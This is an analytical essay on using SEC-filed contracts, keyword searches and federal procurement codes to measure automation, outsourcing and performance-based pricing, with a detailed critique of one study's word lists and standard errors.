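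In November 2026 the SEC proposed a change that could reduce the number of pay contracts companies must file automatically. According to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026), most companies would have two named executive officers, the chief executive and the chief financial officer, instead of five or more. The current rules remain in force for now. If the proposal passes and Item 601 still applies to named executive officers, companies would automatically have to file fewer pay contracts, but they would still have to file other executives' contracts unless these were immaterial.

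The share of contracts that mention AI depends partly on how many employment contracts are filed, because these make up a large part of the total. Suppose that 388 of 1,000 filed contracts concern employment and that 40 of the other 612 mention AI. The share is 4.0 percent. If the number of employment contracts halves, the total falls to 806 and the share rises to 5.0 percent, although the same 40 contracts mention AI. Calculating the share separately for each type of contract avoids this problem.

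The proposal to let companies replace quarterly reports with semiannual ones would mostly affect when contracts become public. The semiannual report would include the exhibits that Item 601 requires, according to *SEC Proposed Rules Would Overhaul Public Company Reporting*, a summary by the law firm Cahill. A large company that chose semiannual reporting could file a January contract in August instead of May, though it would still have to announce the deal on Form 8-K.

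### The Material Contracts Corpus

Until recently, anyone who wanted to study these contracts in bulk had to extract them from EDGAR, where companies file them among other exhibits and label them inconsistently. For *The Material Contracts Corpus*, Adelson and Nyarko (2025) went through about 3.5 million filings from January 2000 to March 2023 and kept the exhibits for merger plans and material contracts, along with any miscellaneous exhibit whose description indicated an agreement. The corpus is free to download and has 1,254,161 filed contracts, or 1,038,766 after they merged entries that pointed to the same file. They did not compare the texts, so copies that a company filed twice under different web addresses remain.

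Two-fifths of the filed contracts came with 8-Ks and a fifth with 10-Ks. Most of the rest came with 10-Qs and with the registration statements that companies file for mergers. A researcher who downloads only annual reports and their attachments therefore misses most of the contracts.

To sort the contracts by type, Adelson and Nyarko labelled 1,993 of them by hand, chosen at random, and trained the seven-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, a language model, on the labels. The model takes in at most 1,024 tokens (word pieces) per contract, or a page or two. It chose the right type for 95 percent of the labelled contracts they had held back for testing.

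| Type | Filed contracts | Share | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, including pay and pension plans | 486,406 | 38.8% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Security (loans, shares, derivatives) | 362,609 | 28.9% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Purchases and mergers | 141,667 | 11.3% | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Services and supply | 89,840 | 7.2% | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Shareholder and governance | 55,881 | 4.5% | 0.91 | 0.94 |
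| Other | 46,149 | 3.7% | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Lease | 36,710 | 2.9% | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Not a contract | 34,899 | 2.8% | 0.92 | 0.88 |

Two-thirds of the corpus is therefore about paying executives and raising money. Outsourcing and equipment supply contracts fall mainly under services and supply, a category with about 3,900 filings a year from all reporting companies, including amendments and repeats. The model is also less accurate on this category than on employment contracts. If its test precision of 0.87 and recall of 0.91 hold for the whole corpus, about 11,700 of the 89,840 contracts it labelled services and supply belong to other categories, and it mislabelled about 7,700 of the roughly 86,000 true services and supply contracts. Searching only this category could also miss some technology licences, because Adelson and Nyarko count licence purchases with mergers and asset sales.

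About 29 percent of the contracts are amendments, which may contain only the sentences that changed. A two-page amendment that adds a robot to an outsourcing deal can score very high on automation terms per thousand words, while an amendment to the price of a fully automated service may contain none. Adelson and Nyarko flag amendments so that users can exclude them. They found the amendments with a simple keyword search, which did better than a trained language model.

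The corpus also lists the parties to each contract. Researchers need these names to credit the robots to the carmaker and not to its supplier. Software extracted the names and linked variants such as "JPMC" and "JP Morgan Chase". In a test on 100 contracts, it found every party. Tracking customers over time is harder because nearly half of the 480,829 parties appear only once.

The number of filed contracts peaked in 2005, a year after the SEC began encouraging companies to attach contracts to their 8-Ks, and has since declined. Adelson and Nyarko do not test whether the SEC's encouragement and the peak are connected. The mix of contracts also changes with the stock market. Shareholder agreements jumped in 2021, probably because many companies went public that year. Newly reporting companies must also file their material contracts from the previous two years.

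Over the same period, the median contract became longer, and harder to read by the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which estimates a US school grade from the length of words and sentences. Longer contracts are more likely to contain a stray match. If an automation term turns up at random once in every 100,000 words on average, a 5,000-word contract has a 4.9 percent chance of containing at least one, and a 10,000-word contract has a 9.5 percent chance. The share of contracts containing a term would nearly double even if their subject matter stayed the same, while the number of terms per thousand words would not change.

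The corpus ends on March 21, 2023, less than four months after the release of ChatGPT, so it can contain very little about generative AI. Anyone who extends it past that date will add only contracts filed under the looser rules on redaction and schedules.

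## Counting automation and technology terms in commercial contracts

Altindag, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Routine Work, Firm Boundaries, and the Rise of Local Supplier Entry*, searched filed contracts for automation and technology terms. They wanted to explain a change in business formation, not to measure adoption. Americans filed 40 percent more applications to start a business in 2019 than in 2005, but the share that led to a firm with employees fell by nearly half. The economists suspected that established companies were handing routine work to outside suppliers, and that many applicants hoped to be those suppliers.

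### Routine work and new suppliers

A company can run its own payroll office or pay a supplier to do the work. Paying a supplier is easier when the company can describe in advance what it wants and check afterwards whether it got it, and routine work is the easiest kind to describe and check. The economists write the gain from outsourcing a piece of work as

S = K − (p + G)

where K is the cost of managing the work in-house, p is the supplier's price, and G is the cost of specifying and checking what the supplier does. The company outsources if S is positive. Suppose that managing payroll in-house costs Tarn Packaging, the invented box maker, $900,000 a year, and that a supplier would charge $600,000. If Tarn also had to spend $400,000 on specifying and checking the work, S would be −$100,000 and payroll would stay in-house. If better record-keeping cut that cost to $200,000, S would be $100,000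 and Tarn would outsource. Nobody has to replace a clerk with a machine for this to happen.

The study calls such a fall in G relative to K "interface compression". It creates local business only if the supplier has to be nearby, as with staffing or facilities support.

To test the idea, the economists compared 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties that share a labour market. For each zone they calculated the share of workers in 2005 whose occupations ranked in the most routine third, on a measure that averages how automated and how repetitive a job is. The average share was 31.4 percent, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 3.1 percentage points. Because local conditions could affect both the kinds of jobs in a zone and the number of new businesses, the economists predicted each zone's routine share from its industries in 1990 and from how routine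 those industries were in other states, and used only the predicted share.

Zones with a routine share one point higher had 27.8 more business applications per 100,000 residents between 2005 and 2019, so a 3.1-point difference corresponds to about 86. They also had more new establishments than otherwise similar zones, though that effect was only about a tenth as large, and their mix of establishments shifted towards those with one to four employees. The extra applications came from routine office work; routine manual work had no detectable effect over the whole period. Controlling for industrial robots lowered the estimate only from 27.8 to 25.3. Altindag and colleagues conclude that the pattern reflects outsourcing rather than machines displacing workers.

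### From contracts to commuting zones

These results show more new businesses, but they do not show that companies were outsourcing to them. For more direct evidence, the economists turned to Exhibit 10 contracts. They took service, supply and licence agreements and searched the full text for three sets of terms:

- Performance: "deliverable", "KPI", "key performance indicator", "SLA", "service-level", "service-level agreement", "statement of work", "performance-based", "outcome-based" and "outcomes-based"
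- Automation and technology: "automatic", "automated", "automation", "algorithm", "artificial intelligence", "machine-learning", "API", "application programming interface", "SaaS", "software-as-a-service", "digital platform", "data integration", "data-exchange", "data-analytics", and "cloud" followed by "based", "computing", "platform" or "service"
- Vendor management: "third-party", "vendor", "managed service", "service provider" and "service level"

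Some entries also cover variants such as plurals, and a hyphen in an entry probably matches either a hyphen or a space. A contract counts as containing a set if any term in the set appears even once. A contract to run a fully automated warehouse therefore gets the same automation score as a flour supply contract with an automatic extension clause.

For each industry, Altindag and colleagues calculated the share of contracts that matched in 2004–2006 and subtracted it from the share in 2017–2019. SEC filings do not show where the parties carry out a contract, so the economists could not assign contracts to places. They projected the industry changes onto commuting zones instead:

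exposure of a zone = sum over industries of (industry's share of the zone's jobs in 2005) × (change in the industry's share of matching contracts)

Suppose the share of contracts with an automation term rises by 20 points among insurers and by 5 points among builders. A zone with 40 percent of its jobs in insurance and 60 percent in construction has an exposure of 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 5 = 11 points. A zone with 10 percent in insurance and 90 percent in construction has an exposure of 6.5 points. Neither zone needs to contain a company that signed any of the contracts.

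The economists then estimated how a zone's exposure varied with its routine share, using the same 1990 prediction. They also built a composite of five measures: changes in performance terms, changes in automation terms, vendor-management terms, the gap in length between credit agreements and other contracts, and the number of contracts per employee in the industry. As a placebo test, which should find no effect if their explanation is right, they used changes in the length of credit agreements.

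| Measure | Effect of one more point of routine employment | Standard error | Effect of a 3.1-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts with a performance term | 0.00122 | 0.00029 | 0.0038 |
| Contracts with an automation term | 0.00174 | 0.00068 | 0.0054 |
| Composite index | 0.01285 | 0.00615 | 0.0398 |
| Words in credit agreements (placebo) | 0.00075 | 0.00067 | 0.0023 |

If the shares run from 0 to 1, as the size of the coefficients suggests, a 3.1-point difference in routine employment is associated with an extra rise of 0.54 percentage points in the share of contracts with an automation term, or about five contracts per thousand. For performance terms, the extra rise is 0.38 points. Both estimates are statistically distinguishable from zero. So is the estimate for the composite, but it adds little independent evidence because the composite includes both sets of terms. "Service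 level" also belongs to both the performance and vendor-management sets, so a single phrase can raise two of the composite's five parts.

The study's tables do not report how much the automation share rose on average, so half a point could be a large or small part of the overall rise. The coefficient would be positive even if automation terms had become rarer in every industry, provided they declined least in industries that employ many people in routine zones.

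The number of contracts is also modest. An appendix table on contract length covers 21,135 contracts from 2000 to 2019, including credit agreements. It also reports three overlapping samples, each of which combines all the credit agreements with one other type. The sample with service agreements has 16,875 contracts, the one with supply contracts has 18,643 and the one with licences has 17,698. Together they total 53,216 and count the credit agreements three times, so subtracting 21,135 leaves twice the number of credit agreements. This implies about 16,000 credit agreements, 2,600 supply contracts, 1,700 licences and 800 service agreements. Service agreements are the type closest to the study's idea, and there are only about 40 a year.

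If the main comparison uses the same 5,100 or so business contracts, each three-year window has around 760. An even spread over 80 industries would leave fewer than ten per industry, and one contract that uses "automatic" incidentally would move an industry's share by more than ten points. Adelson and Nyarko classified many times more filings as services and supply, so a larger sample looks possible.

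A related problem is that the standard errors are probably too small. Altindag and colleagues cluster them by state, which allows for similarities between zones in the same state but treats zones in different states as independent. All 722 zones' exposures come from the same list of industry changes, so zones with many insurance jobs in Connecticut and Iowa receive the same change in insurers' contracts.

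A few industries also dominate the comparison. Insurance accounts for 16 percent of the weight in the study's prediction of routine employment, and the ten most heavily weighted industries account for 54 percent. Insurance, banking and legal services have unusually many routine jobs, while crop farming, coal mining and construction have unusually few. The contract result therefore means roughly that automation terms spread faster in the contracts of insurers, banks and similar companies than in those of farms, mines and builders.

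### Words that match for other reasons

The terms that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues counted in annual reports nearly always referred to AI. The automation list in the contract study is riskier because it includes ordinary words and an ambiguous abbreviation that lawyers also use in ways unrelated to technology.

The most obvious case is "automatic", which can describe contract renewal as well as technology. Many contracts continue after their first term unless one party objects. *CUAD* includes the renewal term among 41 kinds of clause that lawyers check, and *ContractEval* (2025), a test of how well language models find risky clauses, mentions "automatic extensions" in its description of this category. A search for "automatic" would count a contract with that phrase as a match for automation. Insightful (2026), a supplier to the British public sector, offers services for three years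 that then "automatically renew". A search for the whole word "automatic" would miss this clause, but a search that accepts parts of words would find it.

The study does not specify whether its search matched whole words or parts of words, but whole words seem more likely. If it had matched parts of words and ignored capitalization, "API" would have matched "capital" and "SLA" "legislation", and nearly every contract would have counted as both automated and performance-based.

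Even whole-word matches for "API" can be misleading. Teva and Impax's *Supply Agreement* (2016) defines it as an active pharmaceutical ingredient, as does a contract attached to a 10-K filed in February 2026, under which a client provides the ingredient to Halo. Pfizer and Trevena's *Development and Supply Agreement* (2016), which covers the making of a painkiller, defines it as the ingredient that Trevena will provide "as specified in the Statement of Work". That sentence contains terms from both the automation set and the performance set.

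Drug contracts are probably not rare in the sample. About half of the business contracts are supply contracts, and a small drug developer that depends on one manufacturer has to file its agreement with that manufacturer.

"Third-party" is an even worse measure, but it affects only the composite and the appendix because it belongs to the vendor-management set. Contracts usually specify whether a party may assign its rights to a third party, whether third parties can enforce the contract, and who pays if a third party sues. Eisai's *Supply Agreement* (2017), which falls within the study's later window, defines "Third Party Claims." A term that appears in nearly every contract can't distinguish companies that rely heavily on outside vendors from those that don't.

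Under the one-match rule, frequent false matches also make real changes look smaller. Suppose that 60 percent of contracts contain "automatic" in some legal phrase, and that technology terms spread from 10 to 30 percent of contracts, independently of the legal phrases. The matching share rises from 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 64 percent to 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 72 percent. The measured increase is 8 points instead of 20 because most of the contracts that gained a technology term already had a match.

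However, if the same share of an industry's contracts contains false matches in both windows, much of the error cancels out when the economists subtract one share from the other. Random errors in the remaining changes would make the estimate less precise without biasing it in either direction. False matches could produce the study's result by accident only if they increased over time, and increased most in industries with many routine jobs.

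Privacy law could have had that effect. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which applied from May 2018, defines the processing of personal data to include operations "whether or not by automated means". The *Data Processing Addendum* of Britax, a maker of child car seats, repeats those words. The 2018 *Data Processing Addendum* of Odaseva, a data management company, uses "automatic means", the wording of the older European directive. Neither document is an SEC exhibit, but a service contract filed in 2018 or 2019 could easily include the same definition if the supplier handled Europeans' data. The contract would then match the automation set even if the supplier's clerks kept all the records by hand.

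Such clauses belong in contracts for payroll, claims handling and customer records, and insurers and banks hold much personal data. These clauses would therefore tend to raise the automation share in the later window and in the industries that matter most to the result. No published figure shows how many of the study's contracts contain one. Dropping "automatic", "automated" and "API" from the list and rechecking the 0.00174 result would quickly test how much these words matter.

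The vocabulary of genuine technology contracts also changed. In 2005, a company renting software over the internet might have signed with an "application service provider", which matches the vendor-management set but not the automation set. By 2018, the same arrangement would probably be called "software-as-a-service", so the automation share would rise even though the company was still renting software.

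### What the placebo can rule out

Altindag and colleagues use credit agreements to check whether lawyers simply changed how they draft. Companies do not use loan agreements to manage outsourcing, so a general change in drafting should appear in both credit agreements and service contracts, while a change caused by outsourcing should appear only in service contracts. The design is sensible, but the measures differ. The study counts the business contracts that contain particular terms, whereas it counts words in the credit agreements.

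The placebo can address the possibility that legal documents grew longer in industries with many routine jobs and so picked up more stray matches. The estimate is 0.00075, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.0006 to 0.0021. If the word counts are in logarithms, as they are in the appendix, then even at the top of that interval, credit agreements are only 0.6 percent longer where routine employment is 3.1 points higher. General growth in document length is therefore an unlikely explanation.

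A change in vocabulary, such as a new privacy definition, would hardly affect the length of a credit agreement. Such a definition adds perhaps fifty words to a service contract and none to most loans. The placebo's coefficient of 0.00075 is smaller than the 0.00174 for automation terms, but this means little because the first is a change in the length of a document and the second is a change in a share of documents.

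A stricter placebo would search the credit agreements for the same terms. Such agreements often use "automatic" in unrelated ways, for example to say that the whole debt falls due automatically if the borrower goes bankrupt, so this would test whether unrelated uses became more common in legal drafting generally. It would still not detect changes that affect only service contracts, such as the privacy clauses.

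### A trend or a difference in level

In a second reply to the objection about drafting, the economists report in their appendix that business contracts became shorter and less divided into sections relative to credit agreements filed by the same companies, with the largest change in service agreements. They take this as a sign that companies were managing suppliers through simpler contracts.

The estimated trends are tiny. The coefficient for the log length of business contracts is −0.00012 a year, so over 20 years a 10,000-word contract would lose 24 words relative to a credit agreement. For service agreements the coefficient is −0.00025, or a loss of 50 words. The chance that a contract contains a vendor-management term rises by 0.00008 a year relative to credit agreements, or 0.16 percentage points over 20 years. Changes this small do not look like a reorganization of how companies deal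 with their suppliers, even if the estimates are exactly right.

The standard errors are also suspiciously small. For the length of business contracts, the standard error is 0.00002 a year. The lengths of contracts vary enormously, from a few pages to over a hundred. If the standard deviation of log length is about 1, then about 5,100 contracts spread over 20 years should give a standard error of roughly

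1 ÷ (√5,100 × 5.8) = 0.0024

where 5.8 is the standard deviation of the years from 2000 to 2019. That is more than a hundred times the figure in the table. Halving the assumed variation would still leave a gap of about sixty times.

One explanation fits the numbers well. It is an inference from the printed table and not something the economists report. Suppose that the regression was

log words = company effect + year effect + β × (business contract × calendar year)

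without a separate term for the average difference between business contracts and credit agreements. The last variable is 0 for every credit agreement and between 2000 and 2019 for every business contract. Among business contracts it varies by only about 1 percent, so it behaves almost like a yes-or-no marker for the type of contract, multiplied by 2010. In that case β mostly measures how much shorter business contracts are than loans in any year, divided by 2010.

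Multiplying back gives −0.00012 × 2010 = −0.24, with a standard error of 0.04, which would make business contracts about 21 percent shorter than credit agreements. For service agreements the result is −0.50, or about 40 percent shorter. For vendor-management terms it is 0.16, so business contracts would be 16 percentage points more likely to contain one. These differences between loans and supplier contracts are believable, as are their standard errors. If this reading is right, the table shows that service agreements are shorter than loan agreements but gives almost no information about whether either has changed. Altindag and colleagues could settle the question by adding a separate marker for business contracts.

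They offer two further replies. First, performance-based contracts also became more common in federal purchasing, which the habits of SEC filers cannot explain. Second, the number of different business partners named in a company's filed contracts rose by about 1.8 percent a year, while the number of contracts it filed stayed flat. That is a substantial rise of about 40 percent over 20 years, and the regression behind it does not use the comparison with credit agreements, which could confuse a trend with a level. But a company that files a supply contract may be the supplier, so some of the additional partners could be its customers rather than its vendors.

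### Governance and technology use

The economists acknowledge several of these limits, including that they do not observe local contracting. They use listed companies to represent their industries, which assumes that changes in those companies' contracts reflect changes across the industry. Companies need not write identical contracts, but the selection of contracts that become public must not change in a way that could be mistaken for outsourcing. The economists also warn against treating their routine-employment measure as a record of technology adoption.

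The economists interpret the contract terms in the same way. They treat a rise in performance and automation terms as evidence about governance, meaning how a buyer specifies and monitors what a supplier does, and not as evidence that either party installed a machine. A reader who takes the 0.00174 as an effect on automation adoption is claiming more than they do.

Some matches record technology in use. In a contract that a customer filed in 2017, Google promises to store and process the customer's applications and data securely and to provide a console for managing the services. The contract is better evidence of use than a remark about the cloud in an annual report, because it identifies a supplier, a customer and a service. But the clauses on the console and security contain none of the study's automation terms, so whether the contract matches depends on words elsewhere in it, such as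 "Cloud Platform" in the name of Google's product.

A word search doesn't show which party to a contract uses a technology, though someone reading the contract can usually tell. An automated system mentioned in an outsourcing agreement may belong to the supplier or the buyer, or it may be the product that one is selling to the other.

### Clauses that restrict AI

Since the release of ChatGPT, companies have had a new reason to put AI terms into contracts, to control or prevent the use of AI. This does not affect a comparison that ends in 2019, but it would affect the same search extended to later years. Digiday's *How generative AI is changing creator contracts* reports that three advertising agency executives had heard from more clients who wanted contracts to specify that online creators would not use AI to make content. Some clients also asked the agencies not to use it.

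Not all of these clauses are bans. A model clause published by Mondaq, a website for legal commentary, requires a supplier to get the client's written consent before using generative AI in certain ways, for example where it could train on the client's data. One clause in Law Insider's *Generative AI Clause Samples*, a collection from actual contracts, requires a contractor to disclose its use of generative AI to a county government, which may then refuse to allow it. In another, a company declares that it does not use any AI technology or generative AI tools.

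The study's word list includes "artificial intelligence" but not "AI". Unless a definition elsewhere spelled out the abbreviation, the search would miss both the company's declaration that it uses no AI and a clause in which a customer permits a firm called Faculty to use other companies' generative AI products where a project requires them. The second clause is fairly good evidence that Faculty expects to use AI, but it also contains no term from the automation set.

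Law Insider also has a clause that forbids a consultant to use generative AI in providing its services "or in the creation or modification of any Deliverables". The drafter defined generative AI as a "machine learning" tool for creating digital content. "Machine learning" is in the automation set and "deliverable" is in the performance set, so a contract that mentions AI only to forbid it would match both sets.

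## Performance-based terms and their link to automation

Altindag and colleagues counted performance terms such as "deliverable" and "service level" separately from automation terms, and took both as evidence of how buyers manage suppliers. Researchers measuring adoption might also treat the performance terms as indirect evidence of automation, since a supplier that replaces clerks with software has little reason to keep charging per clerk. Whether this inference holds depends on what contracts with performance terms pay for.

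### Four ways to price the same work

Input pricing charges for what the supplier uses, such as hours, staff or materials. Output pricing charges for units of finished work, such as calls answered. Outcome pricing ties the fee to a result the customer wants, such as higher sales. Gain sharing splits a measured saving between the customer and the supplier.

Suppose Tarn Packaging hires a supplier to process its 240,000 invoices a year. The supplier needs 20 clerks at $50,000 each, so its costs are $1 million. The two companies could agree on any of these prices, all of which come to $1.2 million in the first year:

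- Input: $60,000 per clerk
- Output: $5 per invoice
- Outcome: 40 percent of the discounts that Tarn earns by paying its bills early, which start at $3 million
- Gain sharing: the supplier's costs, a fee of $200,000, and half of any reduction in costs below $1 million

In the second year the supplier installs software that reads invoices. The supplier now needs eight clerks and spends $150,000 a year on the software, so its costs fall to $550,000. Invoices also move faster, and Tarn's discounts rise to $3.5 million.

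| Pricing | Tarn pays, year 1 | Supplier's profit, year 1 | Tarn pays, year 2 | Supplier's profit, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $1,200,000 | $200,000 | $480,000 | −$70,000 |
| Output | $1,200,000 | $200,000 | $1,200,000 | $650,000 |
| Outcome | $1,200,000 | $200,000 | $1,400,000 | $850,000 |
| Gain sharing | $1,200,000 | $200,000 | $975,000 | $425,000 |

Automating leaves the supplier worse off only under the per-clerk contract. Under output pricing, the supplier keeps the whole saving, and under gain sharing, it gives half to Tarn.

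Tarn could add service levels to any of the four contracts, such as processing 98 percent of invoices within three days, with a credit for Tarn if the supplier misses the target. Any of them could also include a statement of work, which may describe either the results or the exact methods. A contract can therefore contain "SLA" (service-level agreement) and "statement of work" and still set the price per clerk. Under a strictly performance-based contract, the buyer specifies and pays for results or service levels, not hours or methods. Searching for those terms doesn't distinguish this kind of contract from one priced per clerk.

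### From automation to paying for results

The argument for treating performance terms as a signal of automation is that automation reduces the labour a supplier needs, which makes pricing by the hour or by headcount a poor fit, as it did for Tarn's supplier, and so leads the parties to pay for results instead.

The order of events is a problem for the claim about labour. A supplier that expects to lose money by automating may not automate. Mayer Brown's *Today's Win-Win Approaches for Outsourcing Contracts* (2025) makes this point about pricing by staff numbers, and adds that companies are often disappointed when innovation slows after they outsource. Mayer Brown is a law firm that advises on outsourcing deals, so it has a commercial interest in describing the older contracts as inadequate, but the arithmetic of the Tarn example supports its point about pricing. If pricing has to change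 before anyone automates, a performance term may show only that the supplier now has an incentive to automate.

Contracts can also keep per-head pricing after automation. Tarn's supplier could keep its $200,000 profit by raising its charge from $60,000 to $93,750 per clerk. Tarn would still save $450,000 a year, and the only change in the contract would be a number, which the company could probably redact. Suppliers can also sell automation by the hour. Mayer Brown describes outsourcing agreements that fund innovation through separate projects billed by time and materials, though it thinks they work badly.

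Parties who abandon hourly pricing do not have to pay for results. They can agree on a flat monthly subscription, as companies commonly do for software, or a fee based on usage, so a contract for a fully automated service could contain no performance terms.

Performance terms are not rare in contracts without automation, so the conclusion would not follow even if all three premises were true. A cleaning company, for example, can meet a standard for clean floors with mops. According to *Improving Implementation of Performance-Based Acquisition (PBA) in the Federal Government* (2007), a chapter by the Acquisition Advisory Panel, which Congress created to review procurement law, federal agencies were experimenting with paying for results by 1969. For a time they used the method mainly for basic services such as security, laundry and grounds maintenance. The panel also describes a 1998 government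 study of 26 contracts, in which prices fell by 15 percent on average after agencies switched to performance-based terms. The agencies had wide discretion over which contracts to include, so the 15 percent probably overstates the usual savings. Still, many people evidently thought they could get better value from a results-based contract without new machines.

The outsourcing model that Altindag and colleagues use does not require automation, because suppliers may win business simply by taking over recruiting, scheduling and compliance. Better record-keeping by the buyer can be enough to make outsourcing worthwhile, so a performance term could reflect the buyer's new software even if the supplier's staff work exactly as before.

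Performance terms can be a weak signal of automation, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose 20 percent of service contracts involve an automated service, and 70 percent of these contain a performance term, compared with 50 percent of the rest. Performance terms then appear in 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 54 percent of all contracts. Of the contracts that contain one, 0.14 ÷ 0.54 ≈ 26 percent involve automation. Finding a performance term therefore raises the probability that a contract involves automation from 20 to 26 percent.

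### What the federal figures count

Altindag and colleagues also report federal procurement data, which do not depend on a word search. Contracting officers enter a code for whether each service purchase is performance-based, and the economists compared the codes for fiscal years 2007 and 2019 in 22 categories of service. These are six of them, as percentages of award transactions (not of dollars):

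| Service | Performance-based, 2007 | Performance-based, 2019 | Fixed-price, 2007 | Fixed-price, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 12.1 | 50.0 | 30.5 | 27.7 |
| Utilities and housekeeping | 21.7 | 55.6 | 87.2 | 92.6 |
| IT and telecommunications | 27.9 | 61.1 | 64.1 | 88.7 |
| Professional, administrative and management | 20.1 | 55.4 | 57.8 | 72.7 |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.7 | 10.3 | 86.3 | 92.0 |
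| Construction | 0.2 | 6.8 | 96.5 | 99.2 |

The economists see this pattern as support for their theory. Performance-based purchasing grew most in services that are easy to specify and monitor, and least in construction and architecture, where each job is different. Research and development is an exception, because it is about as hard to specify in advance as any service, yet its share rose by 38 points.

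The figures are even less helpful as a measure of automation. The share rose by 33.9 percentage points for utilities and housekeeping and by 33.2 for IT and telecommunications. If the code followed automation, automation would have spread through housekeeping at least as fast as through IT, which seems unlikely.

A purchase qualifies for the performance-based code, which was never meant to record technology, if it has a work statement that describes results instead of methods, measurable standards, and a way of checking the work against them. Until 2004, 80 percent of the expected spending had to meet this test, according to FPDS's *Performance Based Service Contract*, the definition in the federal procurement database. *Increasing the Use of Performance-Based Service Acquisition* (Burton, 2004), a White House budget office memo, lowered the threshold to anything over 50 percent. The code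 also does not record how the supplier gets paid. In 2006 the government removed wording from its procurement rules that implied performance-based purchases would be fixed-price, on the grounds that the type of contract should depend on risk (Federal Register, *Federal Acquisition Regulation; Change to Performance-based Acquisition*, 2006). Consistent with this, the fixed-price share in the research figures fell slightly while the performance-based share quadrupled.

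The rules also explain much of the gap between IT and construction. Agencies must use performance-based methods as far as practicable when they buy services, but *37.102 Policy*, a section of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), exempts construction, architecture and engineering, and utilities. Construction might have a low share even without the exemption, but because of it, the 6.8 percent share is very weak evidence on whether building work is hard to specify by results.

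The budget office told agencies to make 20 percent of their spending on non-exempt services performance-based in 2002, 30 percent in 2003 and 40 percent in 2004. The reported share rose from 25.5 percent in 2001 to 40.5 percent in 2004, half a point above the target. The Acquisition Advisory Panel warned that an agency behind on its target might label more contracts as performance-based, whether or not the method suited them.

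In 2002 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 25 contracts that five agencies had labelled performance-based. Only nine had all the required elements, according to the panel's account. In about half of the incomplete cases, the GAO thought the agency was right to prescribe methods because the work was complex and risky. Those contracts may have been sound but mislabelled.

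The panel then requested a random selection of 80 high-value transactions from ten agencies. Government Executive's *Panel finds performance-based contracts implemented poorly* (2006) reported that, of the first 48 valid responses, 38 percent applied the method correctly, 23 percent had serious flaws and 40 percent had no performance-based features. In its final report, the panel wrote that it or the agencies had judged more than half of the reviewed contracts not to be performance-based. GAO's *Better Planning and Assessment Needed to Improve Outcomes for Complex Service Acquisitions* (2008) reviewed 138 Department of Homeland Security contracts, mostly for basic services, and found that about half had none of the three elements. GAO did not choose these contracts at random, so this share does not estimate the rate for the whole department.

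The last two reviews came just before or during the first year in the economists' table, so the 2007 figures probably include many false labels. If only half of the IT purchases coded as performance-based in 2007 really were, and officers missed none, the true share that year was about 14 percent instead of 27.9. If the labels were just as unreliable in 2019, the true share that year was about 31 percent, and the rise was 17 points instead of 33. If 80 percent of the 2019 labels were right, the true share was 49 percent and the rise was 35 points. The share probably did rise, but the size of the increase depends on the accuracy of the 2019 labels, which these audits can't establish.

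Procurement officers draft differently from SEC filers, but they had their own reasons to use the label, including a legal preference for the method and a history of numerical targets, so the federal series has a weakness similar to that of a word count. Later comparisons may face another break because the government is rewriting the procurement regulation, including its part on service contracts, according to *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two*, a summary by the law firm Schwabe.

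### Sixty contracts, read by hand

Reading the contracts avoids the problem of unreliable labels but yields a much smaller sample. In *An Empirical Examination of Business Outsourcing Transactions*, Geis (2010) searched about 1,260 service agreements, in an online database drawn mostly from SEC filings, for those in which a company had handed over work it used to do itself. Some contracts were explicitly described as outsourcing in their own text. In others, the customer transferred equipment or other assets to the supplier, which promised to use them to serve the customer. For a few, he had to judge what the customer had done before. He ended up with 60 contracts from 1994 to 2007, ranging from 722 to more than 95,000 words.

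For each contract, Geis recorded how the supplier was paid, what financial incentives it had, who controlled the work, and how either side could leave.

| Main way of paying | Contracts | With financial incentives tied to service levels |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee | 7 | 3 |
| Hourly or cost-plus | 21 | 14 |
| Hourly with a minimum fee | 22 | 9 |
| Guaranteed minimum savings | 1 | 1 |
| Other | 9 | 5 |
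| Total | 60 | 32 |

Service levels of some kind appeared in 86 percent of the contracts, though some were only loose guidelines. A search for performance terms would probably have matched nearly all of them. Yet 43 of the 60 suppliers charged mainly by the hour or by cost, including 23 of the 32 with money at stake on service levels. In this sample, performance terms usually accompanied payment for inputs rather than replacing it.

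Only one contract guaranteed savings, a 1999 deal in which the oil company BP Amoco outsourced human resources work to Exult. None split the savings between the two sides, though Geis expected that such deals existed elsewhere. One of the few contracts that paid for a business result was for running cinemas, and it tied the operator's pay to the theatres' revenue. Suppliers of website hosting, a highly automated service, typically charged a fixed monthly or annual fee, with credits if a server stayed down too long. These two cases are nearly the reverse of what the argument from automation predicts.

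Geis also found that contracts for simple services, such as hosting and call centres, had weaker terms on incentives and control than contracts for complex ones, such as software development and human resources. The simple services are probably easier to automate, so this is also evidence against treating strong performance terms as a sign of automation. The evidence is weak, however, because his measure combines service levels with other rights, such as choosing the supplier's managers.

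He found no clear trend over time, but only eight of the contracts date from 2004 or later. He also warns that his percentages describe his sample and not outsourcing in general, since companies decide which deals are important enough to file. None of the variables he describes records whether the supplier used automation, so his study can't directly measure the link between automation and performance terms. It does show that reading contracts can reveal much about payment that a list of words would miss.

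### Outcome pricing in AI deals

Geis's contracts predate generative AI, and lawyers now report a change in pricing. Morgan Lewis' *The New Outsourcing Equation*, a law firm's blog post, argues that AI can reduce the labour in a service while raising its value, so fees based on staff numbers no longer reflect the economics. It says that approaches such as outcome-based fees, shared savings and usage-based fees are gaining ground. Morgan Lewis' *AI-Enabled Outsourcing* (2026) repeats that pricing is moving from labour towards business value.

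The firm sells advice on negotiating these arrangements, and the blog post ends by offering it. Neither publication gives a number of deals. The claims are plausible, and lawyers who draft contracts may well notice a change before it appears in any dataset, but the claims are not evidence of how common the change is.

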